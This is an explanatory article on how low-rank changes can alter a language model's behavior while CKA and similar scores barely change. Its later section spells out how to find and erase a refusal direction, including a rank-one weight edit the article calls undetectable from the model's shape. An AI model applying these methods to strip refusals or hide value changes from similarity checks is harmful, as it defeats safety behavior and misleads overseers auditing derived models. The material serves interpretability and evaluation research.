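# Low-rank changes that switch a language model's behavior while its overall representations barely change

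## Activations, directions and the comparison of two models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It represents each piece of its input as a long list of numbers, which researchers study to learn how the model arrives at its output. A low-rank change alters those numbers, or the weights that produce them, along only one or a few directions out of thousands. Such a change can sharply alter the model's behavior. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced chat models' refusal of harmful requests to one direction. Yet common scores for comparing the internals of two models, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), can be almost perfect even when the models differ by such a change. This matters most when one model is derived from another, because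 people can easily take near-identical internals as evidence that the newer model kept the older one's values.

### The residual stream

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the current vectors and adding the result back to them. So after any layer, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

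A token enters each layer as a vector x. The layer's first part, attention, fetches information from the vectors of earlier tokens and produces a vector a. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that works on each token separately. It takes x + a as input and produces a vector m. The next layer starts from x + a + m. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

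An activation is the vector a model holds at a given layer and token for a given input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this vector's length as 2,880 numbers for both models, with 36 layers in the larger and 24 in the smaller. A 100-token prompt therefore yields 3,600 activations in the larger model, counting one per token at the start of each layer, or a little over ten million numbers.

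A model's architecture affects what a comparison of activations measures. The gpt-oss models rescale each activation to a standard size before attention and again before the block that follows, so a layer responds more to the proportions within an activation than to its overall length. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream in its V4 models into several parallel vectors per token. Each layer mixes these into a single vector of ordinary size before it computes anything, so anyone comparing activations in such a model has to specify which vector they mean.

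### Directions and concepts

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. The projection of an activation onto a direction is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It measures how strongly the direction is present in the activation.

In a model with only two numbers per token, an activation might be (7.4, 6.8). Its projection onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 5.92 + 4.08 = 10, and its projection onto the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8) is −4.44 + 5.44 = 1. These two projections contain the same information as the original entries, since ten times the first direction plus one times the second gives back (7.4, 6.8).

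Directions are a better unit of study here than single entries. A layer takes its input from the residual stream by multiplying the activation by a matrix, and each row of that matrix gives the activation's projection onto one direction, up to a scaling factor. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect any single entry of an activation to mean anything in particular.

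Many concepts seem to correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts with the classic example, from older models that gave each word one vector. In these models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one gender direction separated both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to whatever a network represents. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes it by treating an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept the input involves. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an input about the Matterhorn could produce an activation with large projections onto directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks. High dimension helps keep the concepts separate,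 because in a space of thousands of dimensions even randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, so moving an activation along one of them barely changes its projections onto most of the others.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs.

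Researchers often confuse two claims about a model's activations. The first is that a person can recover a concept from them, typically by training a simple classifier (a probe). The second, which matters more for questions about behavior, is that the model uses the corresponding direction when it produces its output. A successful probe supports only the first claim. Supporting the second requires changing the activation along that direction and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

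### Variance and principal components

Comparing models requires many activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in general form. Researchers run a fixed set of inputs through a model and stack the activations from one layer into a table, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension. The rows form a cloud of points, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the cloud spreads.

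Suppose four inputs give the two-number model the activations (7.4, 6.8), (8.6, 5.2), (−7.4, −6.8) and (−8.6, −5.2). Their mean is zero, and on a plot they form a long, thin strip from lower left to upper right. Their projections onto (0.8, 0.6) are 10, 10, −10 and −10, and their projections onto (−0.6, 0.8) are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The variance is therefore 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second.

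These two directions are the principal components of the cloud. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to the number of dimensions in the space. A component's variance share is its variance divided by the total variance. Here the shares are about 99 percent for the first component and 1 percent for the second.

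The share of activation variance that a direction accounts for depends on the inputs. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might account for a noticeable share of the variance over a mixture of the two, but almost none over a set of arithmetic problems.

One comparison method that Klabunde and colleagues describe treats the components with the least variance as noise. It keeps just enough principal components to cover a set share of the variance, usually 99 percent, and drops the rest. With the four points above, it would drop the second direction. Whether that loses anything important depends on what the rest of the model does with that direction, which we can't tell from the points alone.

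### Rank

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. Its rank is the number of independent directions its outputs can span, so the outputs of a rank-one matrix all lie on a single line. Any rank-one matrix is the outer product uvᵀ of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, and its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. For example, if u = (2, 1) and v = (3, 1), the rows of the matrix are (6, 2) and (3, 1), both multiples of v.

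Multiplying an activation x by the matrix uvᵀ gives u times the number vᵀx, which is the scalar projection of x onto v times the length of v. The output therefore always lies along u, and only the component of x along v affects it. The matrix maps any activation perpendicular to v, such as (1, −3), to zero.

A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r products of the form uvᵀ, but not as a sum of fewer. A square matrix for a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions has more than eight million entries, but if its rank is one, it can be stored as u and v, which together have 5,760.

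Rank counts the independent directions in which something changes, so a low-rank change can still be large. A low-rank change to the weights can also lead to a higher-rank change in the activations. Even if the altered matrix changes its layer's output along only one direction, later layers process that change nonlinearly, and their activations can differ from the original model's along many directions. Researchers therefore have to check the activations separately.

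### How one model comes from another

Here, a base model is the model someone starts from, and a derivative is a model they make from it by further training or editing. The base may itself be a finished chat assistant. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) uses "family" for a set of models that share a pretrained ancestor.

Full fine-tuning, the most thorough way to make a new model from an existing one, continues training on new examples and can change every weight. The new model has as many weights as the old one, and the procedure doesn't limit the rank of the difference between their weights.

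*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition, called an adapter, to some of the matrices. If W₀ is a frozen matrix, the derivative uses W₀ + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product has a rank of at most r, which the developer picks in advance. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base. For the language model GPT-3, whose matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288, Hu and colleagues considered adapters of rank one or two. At rank four, with two matrices adapted in each layer, the adapter takes up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀. The derivative then has the same shape as its base, with no separate part that shows where the change is.

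Researchers can also edit a model's weights directly, without further training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues change one fact by changing one matrix. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, they compute a vector that represents the subject as input to a middle layer, then search for an output vector at that layer that leads the model to answer "Paris". They add a rank-one term to the layer's matrix so that it maps the first vector to the second while disturbing other stored associations as little as possible. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes this update in the form given above, as a column vector times a row vector.

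### From similar activations to similar values

One way to compare a base model with a model derived from it is to run the same inputs through both and compare their activations layer by layer. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes CKA as a standard tool for this, and recent work uses it widely. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared pretrained models with their instruction-following versions and found that the middle layers were stable and most of the change was near the output. *PRISM* (2026) reports nearly identical representations at every layer before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs.

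These findings are consistent with what Zhao and colleagues call the surface alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mostly draws out what pretraining put in place and adjusts the style. Other researchers expect values to carry over as well. Câmara, who founded a company that develops its own language models, argues that national models built on foreign weights inherit the cultural defaults of their base. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in how models score value-laden words back to the base models, though by examining outputs rather than comparing activations. Even if a derivative's activations match those of its base, it may not have kept the base's values, because how much a representation changes and how much it matters to the output are different quantities, as the title of *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal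 Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) suggests.

Testing the inference requires a definition of values that does not depend on activations. This section's working definition is value-relevant behavior, meaning what a model refuses, recommends or asserts across a specified set of prompts. Refusal is the easiest of these to measure. Arditi and colleagues gave models a fixed list of harmful instructions and counted the replies that contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because a reply can avoid those phrases and still be harmless or incoherent, they also used a separate classifier to judge whether each reply was safe. One could measure recommendations by recording which of two policies a model favors, and assertions by recording what it states as fact about a disputed event.

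This definition does not settle whether a model has values in any deeper sense. Its results also depend on the prompts, so two models that agree on one list of prompts may disagree on another. But it makes the claim "the derivative kept the base's values" falsifiable.

A small change in a model's activations can greatly change its behavior because how strongly later layers respond to a direction has no fixed relation to that direction's share of the variance. If a later layer of the two-number model triggered a refusal whenever the projection onto (−0.6, 0.8) was positive, flipping the sign of that projection would reverse whether the model refuses each of the four inputs. Each activation would move only 2 units, although the activations lie about 10 units from their center.

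## How similarity scores weigh a change in one direction

In the two-number model, flipping the sign of one projection reverses every refusal, yet CKA between the original and flipped activations is exactly 1, its highest value. CKA depends only on how the activations for a set of inputs are arranged relative to one another, and the flip doesn't change that arrangement. Other small changes do lower CKA, but by amounts that depend on variance and not on behavior. For simple changes, a few lines of algebra give these amounts exactly.

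### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* as a way to compare neural networks. CKA takes two tables of activations, X and Y, one from each model, with the same inputs in the same order. It first centers each table by subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column.

The next step is to take the dot product of every pair of rows within a table, which means multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. The dot product is large and positive when two activations lie far from the center on the same side, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. For n inputs, this gives an n-by-n matrix for each model, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices when we treat each as one long vector. An equivalent formula is easier to work with:

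CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

This formula is called linear CKA, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of similarity between two inputs. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with the one they tried, and most later work uses linear CKA.

Rotating or reflecting all the activations in one table changes none of their dot products, so CKA stays the same. Multiplying them all by the same positive number also leaves CKA unchanged, because it scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The sign flip in the two-number model is a reflection. The first two activations, written as projections onto the two principal components, are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their dot product is 99. After the flip they are (10, −1) and (10, 1), and their dot product is still 99.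 The flip also preserves the dot product of every other pair.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two networks that start from different random weights can represent the same things along different axes. But a base model and its derivative usually share the same axes. If someone edits only one layer, the later weights still respond to the original directions. A reflection at the edited layer can therefore change behavior without lowering CKA at all.

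Centered kernel alignment (CKA) deliberately gives more weight to high-variance directions. "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited," which proposed CKA, argues against scores that stay the same under every invertible linear transformation (any linear change that another linear change can undo), because they would treat a direction with tiny variance the same as one with large variance. Networks trained from different random weights had similar large principal components, which the paper takes as a sign that a direction's scale carries information.

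### Procrustes distance and canonical correlation

Procrustes distance compares the activations more directly, by rotating or reflecting one table to fit the other as closely as possible and then measuring the remaining mismatch. The squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*. Here ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions). If Y is a copy of X without one principal component of variance L, the squared distance is nL.

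Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each model so that the projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair whose projections are uncorrelated with those of the first, and so on. One common score is the average of these correlations. A component's variance doesn't affect this score, so erasing any one of 42 components lowers it from 1 to 41/42, or 0.976. In a layer with 2,880 dimensions, erasing one would leave the score above 0.999.

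CCA also needs more inputs than dimensions. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score which, like CCA, is unchanged by invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs, provided the activations for different inputs are linearly independent. Using CCA to compare two 2,880-dimensional layers on 1,000 prompts would therefore be meaningless.

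### Three changes at one layer

Suppose a derivative model differs from its base by a single edit to the activations at one layer, and we compute CKA at that layer. Let the base's principal components have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let S be the sum of the squared variances. If X holds the base's activations as projections onto these components, then XᵀX is diagonal, with entries nλ₁, nλ₂ and so on, because the projections are uncorrelated. Its Frobenius norm is therefore n√S.

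The simplest edit adds the same vector, such as a steering vector, to every activation. Each column's entries and mean shift by the same amount, so centering removes the change and CKA is exactly 1, however long the vector is. In the two-number model, adding 2 units along (−0.6, 0.8) changes the projections onto that direction from 1, −1, −1 and 1 to 3, 1, 1 and 3. All four are now positive, so the model refuses every input.

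Erasing a principal component of variance L sets one column of projections to zero. The numerator, ‖XᵀY‖², falls from n²S to n²(S − L²), and ‖YᵀY‖ becomes n√(S − L²). The score is then

CKA = (S − L²) / (√S √(S − L²)) = √(1 − L²/S)

If the edit erases several components, the sum of their squared variances replaces L². Directional ablation removes one direction from every activation, and that direction is usually not a principal component. If its variance is L, the same ratio gives a score of at least √(1 − L²/S), so the formula is a lower bound for erasing any single direction.

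An edit can also add variance along a direction the base did not use. Suppose the new projections have variance a and are uncorrelated with all the existing ones. They contribute nothing to XᵀY, so the numerator stays at n²S, while ‖YᵀY‖ grows to n√(S + a²). This gives

CKA = S / (√S √(S + a²)) = 1 / √(1 + a²/S)

Suppose a layer's activations have one component of variance 40, one of variance 20 and forty of variance 1. The total variance is 100, so each variance is also a percentage of the total, and the sum of the squared variances is S = 1,600 + 400 + 40 = 2,040. Erasing a component of variance 1 leaves CKA at √(1 − 1/2,040), or 0.9998, while erasing the component of variance 20 leaves it at 0.897. A behavior could produce a component that large if about half the prompts triggered it and their activations lay far from those of the other prompts. Adding a new direction has a similar effect,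 leaving CKA at 0.9998 for a variance of 1 and 0.914 for a variance of 20.

Erasing all forty small components, which together make up 40 percent of the total variance, would leave only 2 of the 42 components, but CKA would still be 0.990.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that, for small changes in any number of directions, the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change's size and higher powers. The terms proportional to the size itself are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. Halving a small change therefore cuts the drop to about a quarter or less. The drop is smaller still for variance added along a new direction, because it is proportional to a², and a is the square of the typical displacement. Halving the displacement then cuts the drop to about a sixteenth.

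### Concentrated variance

The effect of erasing a component also depends on how the remaining variance is spread. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measures this spread with the participation ratio, the squared total variance divided by S. The ratio is 1 when all the variance is in a single direction and equals the number of dimensions when the variance is spread evenly across them. In the worked example it is 10,000/2,040, or about 4.9. If s is the erased component's share of the total variance, L²/S equals s² times the participation ratio. In this example, CKA falls below 0.99 only if the erased component has more than about 6.4 percent of the variance.

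In language models, the variance can be much more concentrated. The same paper reports participation ratios of 1.4 for the last layer of GPT-2 small and 1.17 for the last layer of GPT-2 medium. At 1.17, the largest component must hold more than 85 percent of the variance, and the second largest can hold at most about 8 percent. Erasing any one component other than the largest would therefore leave CKA above 0.996.

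GPT-2 depends on components that hold very little of the variance in its activations. Keeping only the leading 32 components of its last layer, which cover at least 99 percent of the variance, severely damaged the model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 29.3 to 269. Yet by the formula for erasure, CKA between the full and truncated activations would be above 0.9999.

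Pushing activations along the eight directions of highest variance changed the output only a fifth as much as pushing them along random directions. Across six models from three families, near-normal behavior required 70 to 90 percent of a layer's dimensions.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports a similar finding for trained steering vectors. Only 1 to 2 percent of their squared length lay in the space spanned by the top tenth of principal components, compared with about 10 percent for a random vector. But the paper also warns that high variance does not imply either high or low influence on the output. Even so, CKA's response depends mostly on variance share.

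### Scores proportional to variance

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares CKA with normalized Bures similarity, which uses the nuclear norm where CKA uses the Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm adds the singular values directly, while the Frobenius norm squares them first. In the paper's example, replacing one principal component with random noise of the same variance lowers CKA to about 1 − L²/S and normalized Bures similarity to about 1 − L/T, where T is the total variance. The drop in normalized Bures similarity is therefore proportional to the component's share of the variance rather than to the square of its variance.

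If an edit erases the component instead of replacing it, both scores are the square roots of these expressions. Normalized Bures similarity is also the cosine of an angular version of Procrustes distance, which Cloos and colleagues rescale to run from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. For the layer in the worked example, the three scores are:

| Erased components | Share of variance | CKA | Normalized Bures similarity | Angular Procrustes score |
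|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of variance 1 | 1% | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 0.936 |
| The one of variance 20 | 20% | 0.897 | 0.894 | 0.705 |
| The one of variance 40 | 40% | 0.464 | 0.775 | 0.564 |
| All forty of variance 1 | 40% | 0.990 | 0.775 | 0.564 |

The last two edits remove the same amount of variance, but CKA falls by more than half when that variance lies in one component and by 1 percent when it is spread over forty. The other two scores respond the same way to both edits.

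The angular score drops visibly even for the smallest edit, partly because converting to an angle stretches the scale near a perfect match. Converting CKA this way would turn 0.9998 into about 0.986, which makes the drop easier to see on a chart but adds no information. To judge whether 0.986 is low, we would have to compare it with the score after a change that didn't matter.

Cloos and colleagues also tested what a high score guarantees. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the numbers reached a CKA near 1, but a simple classifier still recovered less about the monkeys' task from them than from the real recordings. When they pushed CKA and the angular Procrustes score toward different targets at once, they found that a high Procrustes score forced CKA to be high, but CKA could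 be high without a high Procrustes score.

### Deleting components from real models

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a similar test on BERT, a language model with 768 dimensions per layer. They deleted principal components from the activations at one layer, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured how far the remaining activations were from the originals and how well a probe could still use them to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a distance as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random weights.

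At the last layer, CKA did not cross this threshold until they had deleted 97 percent of the components. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent (guessing would give 50 percent). Procrustes distance crossed its threshold when about 85 percent of the components had been deleted and the probe's accuracy was 70 percent. PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the activations, crossed its threshold at about 55 percent deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 75 percent.

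PWCCA's sensitivity is also a drawback, because the score reacts so strongly to a model's random starting weights that it is hard to use for anything else. When Ding and colleagues compared copies of BERT trained from different random weights, the PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two copies was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer in the same copy. Procrustes distance did reasonably well on both tests and across a larger set of benchmarks, although on one set of models no score predicted differences in performance on unfamiliar data better than chance.

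*Normalized Space Alignment* (Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh, 2024) repeated the deletion test on an image classifier. The threshold was 99 percent of components for CKA, 96 percent for a score based on topology, and about 90 percent for the paper's own score, which compares the distances between pairs of inputs.

These thresholds are probably too lenient for comparing a base model with its derivative. Two copies of BERT trained from different random weights differ in many ways that have nothing to do with behavior, whereas a derivative starts from its base's weights. A better baseline would be another model fine-tuned from the same base for about as long on harmless data. Against that baseline, a CKA of 0.99 might look unusually low. But a change that leaves CKA at 0.9998 could easily be smaller than the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

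Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of score matters little under certain conditions. They consider two networks whose activations at two adjacent layers can be converted into each other by a linear map plus a constant vector, with no information lost. They prove that if both networks solve the same task, and the task is hard enough to require all their units, the individual units must match too. But an edit that erases a direction loses information, and a model edited to answer requests its base refuses no longer solves the same task.

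### Low scores without a change in function

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. In the worked example, adding a new direction with variance 100 lowers it to 0.41, even if no later layer uses that direction. Multiplying the projections onto one of the small components by 10 lowers it to 0.43, although the next layer could undo the change by dividing by 10. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the effect of adding noise in many directions at once and concludes that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

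Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analyzed how CKA changes when some of the inputs move far in one direction while the rest stay fixed. They derived the value CKA approaches as the distance grows, which is often close to zero and does not depend on the direction. Moving a single input far enough has the same effect. In an image classifier, they moved the activations of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell toward zero, but a single linear classifier still correctly labeled more than 90 percent of both the original and the moved activations.

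A low-rank change that only certain prompts trigger often shifts the representations of those prompts along one direction. The CKA similarity score barely changes if the shift is small and drops sharply if it is large, whether or not later layers use that direction.

Davari and colleagues then trained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and could even arrange the grid of scores into the shape of a Christmas tree. Making the layers look all alike or all different lowered accuracy only from 85.9 percent to about 85.4. These experiments compared layers within a network rather than a base model with one derived from it. Still, the researchers urge particular caution where nobody knows or controls how a model was made, such as with openly released pretrained models.

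### Errors from a limited set of inputs

The formulas above treat the variances as known, but researchers estimate them from a sample of inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of image models, linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, while a version of CKA that gives more weight to close neighbors needed 30,000.

With too few inputs, CKA can be high even between unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance level grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For normally distributed activations with equal variance in every direction, it is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. Two unrelated models with 2,880-dimensional layers would score about 0.74 on a sample of 1,000 prompts. When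 a few directions dominate the variance, the participation ratio replaces d, and the chance level is much lower.

They also found that reporting the best score among many pairs of layers inflates the result. To correct for this, they shuffle the inputs of one model many times, recompute the score each time, and use the results to set a new zero point. After this correction, much of the evidence that large networks are converging on one shared representation disappeared, although the networks still matched in which inputs are close neighbors.

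The shuffling correction adds little to a comparison of a base model and its derivative, because the two are already known to be related. If the shuffled scores put the new zero at 0.5, a linear rescaling would turn a CKA of 0.9998 into 0.9996. The small gap between the score and 1 matters for such a pair, and shuffling doesn't show how large a harmless gap would be.

In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average across samples. One source of bias is that the usual calculation compares each input with itself as well as with the others, which adds spuriously large values. They instead propose a distance based on the difference between the two models' centered matrices of dot products. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimator, and their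 bound on its error tightens as the two models become more alike.

That makes it attractive for comparing closely related models, but the distance gives small components no more weight than CKA does. Erasing a component of variance L produces a squared distance proportional to L², so the component of variance 20 counts 400 times as much as one of variance 1. Xiong and colleagues also warn that resampling the data, the standard way to estimate the uncertainty, is unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. Testing whether two models differ at all therefore requires another method.

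### Layers, inputs and token positions

The algebra covers only the layer where the change happens, and later layers can amplify the change. In the worked example, erasing a component of variance 1 leaves CKA at 0.9998. Suppose the next layer of the base model multiplies the projections onto that component by 5 and writes the result along an unused direction. The two directions then vary together as one component of variance 26. The edited model lacks this component, so CKA at that layer falls to 0.867.

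A constant vector can start to affect CKA in the same way. The next layer's MLP might respond to the added vector on some inputs and not others, so the shift is no longer the same for every input. Even the rescaling step at the start of a layer can cause this, because it divides each activation by its own size. CKA would be exactly 1 just before that step but could be lower just after it.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two models produce different outputs from the same input, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises entirely in the final step that produces the output. But the difference may appear only in the last few layers, and an average over all layers would dilute it. It also doesn't have to be large on any particular score.

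The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of score. Suppose the component of variance 20 comes entirely from a gap between prompts that trigger a behavior and prompts that don't, with half the prompts in each group. The variance from such a gap is p(1 − p) times the square of the gap, where p is the fraction of prompts that trigger the behavior. If p falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, the variance drops from 20 to 7.2, and erasing the component leaves CKA at 0.985 instead of 0.897. At 1 percent, CKA is 0.9998, even though the edit and its effect on any prompt that triggers the behavior are the same in all three cases.

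The choice of token positions has a similar effect. Some comparisons use only the activation at the last token of each prompt, and others average the activations over all tokens. If a change affects one token in a 100-token prompt, averaging shrinks the displacement to a hundredth of its size and its variance to a ten-thousandth.

Both models also need to process identical text. If each generates its own continuation of a prompt, their activations will differ partly because the text differs. A low similarity score would then reflect differences that are already visible in their replies.

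## Erasing a direction: refusal

Refusal is the clearest known case of a behavior that a change along one direction can switch off. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing a single direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, in most cases nearly to zero, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later studies found other directions with similar effects, and distinguished refusing a request from recognizing that it is harmful.

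### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. After each instruction, a chat template adds a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. They recorded activations at these tokens because the model has processed the whole instruction by then but has not yet produced any of its reply. For a given layer and token, they subtracted the average activation over the harmless instructions from the average over the harmful ones. This gives a difference-in-means vector, r, which they divided by its length to get the refusal direction, r̂.

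Averaging cancels most of what varies from one instruction to the next, such as the topic, and keeps whatever differs consistently between the two sets. Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in more ways than the model's tendency to refuse them, so the subtraction yields only a candidate direction. The researchers then had to test it by changing activations along it.

First they added r to the activations at one layer, at every token, while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models then refused many requests they would normally have answered. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

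Then they erased the direction while the models answered 100 harmful instructions. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a stock refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97 to 15 percent. Some of the safe replies were not refusals. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

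The edited Llama-3 8B could still write out a standard refusal when asked to repeat one, so erasure did not work simply by stopping the model from producing phrases like "I cannot".

The result may extend beyond transformers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) looked for the refusal representation in a state-space model, which passes information between tokens without attention. A single rotation mapped the representation from a transformer's activation space into the state-space model's, where it still controlled refusal.

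### Erasure as a projection

Directional ablation subtracts from each activation x its component along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Here r̂ᵀx is the projection of x onto the direction, so the subtraction removes the part of x along r̂ and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged.

In the two-number model, the activation (7.4, 6.8) has a projection of 1 onto (−0.6, 0.8), so erasing that direction moves it to (8, 6). The activation (8.6, 5.2) has a projection of −1 and also moves to (8, 6). The model used to refuse the first input and answer the second, but later layers now receive the same activation for both. In a real model, the two activations would still differ along thousands of other directions.

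Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every token and every layer, after both the attention and the MLP. They had to repeat the erasure because later layers can write the direction back into the residual stream.

The same effect is possible without touching any activation while the model runs. Suppose a matrix W takes in a vector t and adds Wt to the residual stream. Replace it with

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

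The subtracted term is the column r̂ times the row r̂ᵀW, so the change has rank one. The new output W′t is the old output Wt without its component along r̂.

We can make this change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. These are the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector, and the output matrices of the attention and the MLP in every layer. We also need to remove the component along r̂ from any constant vectors that the layers add. Then neither the starting vector nor anything a layer adds to it has a component along r̂, so the running sum never acquires one. Erasing the component after each addition produces exactly the same sums, so the two procedures give the same outputs.

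A 32-layer model such as Llama-3 8B has 65 of these matrices, two per layer plus the embedding. The edit adds a rank-one matrix to each. These rank-one matrices share the column r̂ but have different rows, because each original matrix wrote to that direction differently. As with a merged adapter, the edited model has the same architecture and matrix sizes as the original, so the edit can't be detected from them.

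Setting the projection to zero is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a model's projections cluster around 8 for harmful prompts and around 3 for harmless ones. Erasure would move both groups to 0, a value the model's projections may never normally take. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports that erasure made one model, again not a transformer, produce nonsense. Setting every projection to 3 instead would keep activations in a familiar range. At the edited layer, CKA would be the same either way, because the two results differ only by a constant vector.

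### What else changed

To find out whether the edit damaged anything else, Arditi and colleagues ran the original and edited models on standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, ARC has science questions, and GSM8K has math word problems. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by these numbers of percentage points:

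| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

None of the 15 scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K changed by more than 1.5 points, and about as many rose as fell. Only Yi 34B's drop on MMLU was too large to explain as noise. Among the smaller models, Qwen 7B was the main exception, losing 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU.

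TruthfulQA scores fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test is closely related to refusal, since it includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version offered possible motives for a cover-up. If value-relevant behavior includes what a model asserts, the edit changed more than refusal.

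Some of this loss comes from how the researchers estimated the direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal while changing replies to harmless prompts as little as possible. Erasing a trained direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40 percent less, on average, than erasing the difference-in-means direction. For Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction and to 56.7 with the trained one. The difference in means presumably picks up other contrasts between the two sets of prompts, and erasing it removes those as well.

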